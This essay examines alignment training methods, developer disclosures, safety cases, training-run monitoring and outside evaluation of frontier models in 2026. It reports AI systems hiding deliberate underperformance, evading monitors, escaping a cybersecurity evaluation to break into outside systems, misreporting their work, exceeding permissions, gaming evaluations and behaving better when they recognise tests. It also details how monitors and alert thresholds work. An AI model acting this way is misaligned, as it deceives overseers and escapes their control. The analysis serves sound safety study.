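Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training a model on what to avoid is structurally safer than training it on preferences. Preferences depend on the user and the situation, and no finite set of comparisons can capture them fully. Errors and forbidden acts are easier to define, Cheng argues, because each can be checked separately. Each new prohibition also removes some bad answers without letting earlier ones back in, so after enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining answer should be acceptable.

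That last step is doubtful, because a refusal to discuss the health benefits of yogurt breaks few prohibitions but is useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and logic.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can name the facts an answer should include, but not all the ways the answer might mislead. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier claim about what developers can list, though both can be true. "Don't make false statements" is a single prohibition, but a detector would have to recognise an unlimited number of false statements.

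Cheng's evidence is also weaker than it appears. One method he cites penalises wrong answers to maths problems without rewarding right ones, and performs as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. But a test that identifies the wrong answers also identifies the right ones, so this result doesn't show that prohibitions are easier to define. Cheng counts Constitutional AI as another success for prohibitions, although its AI judge also chooses the better of two answers.

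Whether a model can game a prohibition depends on the detector and on what else the training rewards. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers contain an invented citation. A detector catches 95% of these answers, and training subtracts 2 points from each one caught. In the second row, another reward adds 1 point to every such answer, caught or not, because judges find these answers convincing.

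| Answers with an invented citation | Reference policy | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other reward for them | 20% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| One extra point for sounding convincing | 20% | 11% | 21% | 65% |

With no other reward, the prohibition works well even though the detector is imperfect. In the second row, it works at first, but stronger training then makes the inventions the detector misses common, as in the earlier example of a penalty on agreement. Cheng's proposal to combine prohibitions with preference learning could cause the same problem, since people can prefer a convincing falsehood.

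A program can check some prohibitions exactly, such as a ban on calling a particular tool. Training then can't reinforce violations that the check missed, because there are none, although the model may find another way to cause the same harm. Developers usually need a fallible judge to decide whether the model has broken a rule about accuracy, which Cheng counts among the easier cases.

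## How developers disclose and manage the remaining failures

Developers can fix some failures of preference tuning with better data or more careful training, but others are inherent in the method. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They add that the boundary between the two is soft.

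Some problems are tractable, including unrepresentative judges and careless mistakes. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, and about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, but another developer could choose differently. Companies often pay judges per example, which encourages them to rush, but this can be changed.

A fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly even when they have all the information they need. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Another is that good feedback is expensive. Long conversations take longer to judge than short ones, so a fixed budget covers fewer of them. Casper and colleagues predicted in 2023 that this would make RLHF less effective in long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that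 weakness in ChatGPT two years later.

Casper and colleagues classify judges' biases as a tractable problem, along with the sycophancy those biases can encourage. Tractable problems can still do a lot of harm. A sycophantic GPT-4o update reached a product with hundreds of millions of users.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" recommends handling the fundamental problems by either not using RLHF or compensating with other safeguards. A developer that uses RLHF has to treat its model as only partly aligned. It should state what training rewarded, so that others know which side effects to look for, and measure qualities the reward left out, because the model will usually score well on the reward. It should keep the model away from work where those tests found serious failures. It also has to monitor the model in use, since no test covers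 every prompt, and keep an earlier version ready in case it needs to roll back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Casper and colleagues also proposed disclosures that would let outsiders check this work. Companies would publish how they selected and trained judges and chose examples, what kind of feedback they collected, and how the reward model and policy performed in tests, including adversarial ones. They would also describe the failures they expect and how they plan to detect and correct them.

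### From training details to test results

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT already met much of this standard. It described the contractors, their instructions and how often they disagreed, and gave examples of answers that were still bad after tuning. Developers now publish most of their safety findings in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the findings for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

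The table compares the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's overview, and the results on safeguards and agentic safety in Anthropic's executive summary. The full cards are much longer, so "no result" in the last two columns doesn't mean the company ran no test.

| | InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sources | Reported in detail | Mentions better grading, but no reward sources | Not described |
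| Sycophancy | No result | No result | No result |
| Deception | No result | Reported: can hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes evade monitors when told to | No result |
| Long conversations | No result | Reported: resists jailbreaks better in longer interactions | Reported: safer on biological weapons, less safe on surveillance and influence operations |
| Known residual failures | Reported: hedging, accepting false premises, toxic text on request | Reported: harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported: as an agent without production safeguards, refused malicious requests least often of the models tested |

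Readers can learn more about the reward from the 2022 paper and more about behaviour from the 2026 summaries. The newer results are useful to customers. A company that builds an agent on Opus 5.5, for example, has been warned not to rely on the model alone to refuse malicious requests. But the results don't help outsiders find what causes the behaviour. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to its grading during reinforcement learning, but the overview doesn't identify the rewards. OpenAI could trace the goblin metaphors only because it could compare its own reward signals.

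OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback to test for sycophancy before launches, so the missing sycophancy results are also awkward for the company. Someone who reads only the overview can't tell how Astra did on sycophancy.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

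The model's main faults were that it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was still hard to train a model to push through obstacles without exceeding its permissions.

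Training could easily produce this combination of useful persistence and unauthorised action. If the reward depends on whether the agent finished the task, an agent that stops to ask for permission may earn less than one that carries on. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it shelved the model and planned to investigate.

A single overall score could have hidden the problem. Suppose three measures changed as follows:

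| Invented score | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 80% | 90% |
| Stays within scope | 97% | 94% |
| Reports its actions honestly | 96% | 92% |
| Average | 91% | 92% |

The new model would pass a launch rule based on the average but fail one that forbids any alignment measure from getting worse. At 10 million tasks a day, the three-point drop in the second row would mean 300,000 more tasks a day in which the model exceeded its scope. Developers therefore need separate minimum scores for failures that better performance elsewhere can't make up for.

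OpenAI had reasons to launch, including a developer conference the next day, so its decision to pull the model is better evidence that alignment tests can affect a release than a written promise would be. Still, Jain's published remarks include neither scores nor a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also kept the base model and hoped to train it further for later releases.

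GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The newer model may have had a much milder form of the fault, or OpenAI may have decided that other safeguards were enough. Published scores for all three models on the same test would show which explanation is right.

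### What a safety case has to argue

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power already use safety cases.

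OpenAI wants such arguments during training because an agent can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so a finished model would still need a separate argument.

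A safety case has to connect test results to a conclusion, not just list them. OpenAI has since asked Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to check four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. The table shows evidence that could support each claim and a finding that would undermine it.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
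| Training did not encourage subversion | Reviews of training tasks and graders | A grader that gave high scores for cheating |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Stress tests and adversarial testing | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of its actions | An attempt that monitoring had missed |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests in which the model tries to hide its plans | A model that succeeds in hiding them |

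Following OpenAI's guidelines would produce some of this evidence. They call for manual and automated reviews of training data, and for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would stop further work if that rate passed a set limit. They would also store records of agents' actions so that nobody, including an agent, could alter them. Graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since training on that reasoning could teach the model to conceal its plans.

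Some evidence already counts against the last claim in the table. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The company responds that it had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is a reasonable defence of the model's inclinations, but it doesn't restore confidence in the monitors. A safety case for Astra would have to rely less on them, for instance by showing that the model couldn't reach anything important even if it evaded detection.

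Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a series of numbered claims to argue that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. Among them are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report then lists ways in which the argument could fail. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger. Sudden changes are a particular difficulty during training, because a developer has to use evidence from the current model to decide whether to continue a run, and the model may behave differently after more training.

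A safety case can also fail if it treats safeguards as more independent than they are. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same actions, one in ten gets past. A model that is good at finding security flaws might use that skill both to escape its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and to disable a monitor.

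thezvi regards the guidelines as a large improvement on current practice, but doubts they would make an adequate safety case for much more capable systems. The guidelines ask developers to list the remaining risks, and such a list can omit a risk that nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard. The guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and he would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff too.

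OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

### Monitoring and stopping a run

Documentation is of little use if a developer can't stop a run when something goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the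 alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A real incident tested the system on 20 September, when an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection therefore met OpenAI's target, but the response took longer than the August rule would allow for a likely critical violation. Guidelines that OpenAI published eight days after the incident recommend pausing such runs automatically.

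### When tests become targets

Most of these disclosures come from the companies that make the models, and those companies choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise. Even an honest developer uses test results to decide what to change, so scores can improve faster on the tested cases than elsewhere, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like its blackmail tests.

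Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test:

| Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour seen in tests | Chance that 1,000 tests find none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 82% |

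The model is equally unsafe in every row. A developer who saw test results improve from one release to the next might conclude that alignment was improving, when the model had only got better at recognising tests. Running more tests of the same kind would help somewhat, but realistic tasks and records of actual use would help more. OpenAI moved towards realistic tasks by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

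Commercial pressure can affect what a company does with bad results. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public and that different safety policies could put them on different release schedules. OpenAI restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

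According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, then resigned and argued that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Robinson thinks a poor safety culture is a deeper problem than the lack of any particular rule. A company with such a culture can still publish a frank system card, since disclosing a fault doesn't oblige the company to fix it before launch.

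### What outside evaluation has caught

Outside evaluators can run tests that the developer did not choose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

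Both findings could be correct. Suppose Sol attempts such an attack in 20% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, while Astra attempts it in 15% of runs and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Astra would be better behaved, but it would complete an attack in 13.5% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol. A developer that reported only how often its model attempts an attack would leave out part of the danger.

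Independent testing also allows comparisons between companies. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences are too large to come from small changes in wording. But the test covered only 25 scenarios, and a model may have scored low partly because it was trained on similar cases or recognized the test.

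In September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the arrangements. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

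OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Critics, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The agreements are too recent to tell what problems the evaluators can find under them.

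METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Outside review is useful even when the reviewer agrees with the developer's conclusion, because a sound conclusion may rest on an argument that will fail for the next model.

### Staged release and legal duties

In a staged release, a few people use a model before many do, so that problems appear while the damage is still limited. This worked for OpenAI's internal model for long-running tasks, because limited use by employees exposed unexpected failures. OpenAI also gave users more control over the model before restoring access. But a small release can only reveal failures that someone is looking for or that users recognise. It worked less well for GPT-4o, whose trial users seemed to like the flattering update.

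Laws can require developers to take some of these steps, but they cover only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company will meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. It addresses catastrophic and systemic risks, so it probably does little about padded answers or everyday flattery. Internal tests, monitoring and outside evaluators found the failures described in this section, and none is known to have emerged from a legal filing. So far, such laws may have helped mainly by making some risk management compulsory.

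American federal guidance covers training more broadly but is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include outside audits, approval by senior leaders before a run resumes, and checks that the shutdown mechanism works before agents restart. The agencies also ask developers to report near misses, which would cover some blocked attempts that OpenAI's guidelines might not count as incidents.

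Voluntary rules leave a company that holds back at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. OpenAI has proposed shared limits to address this, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond each limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. That check could be hard to pass, given what OpenAI found about Astra's ability to evade its monitors. The proposal doesn't yet specify the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.
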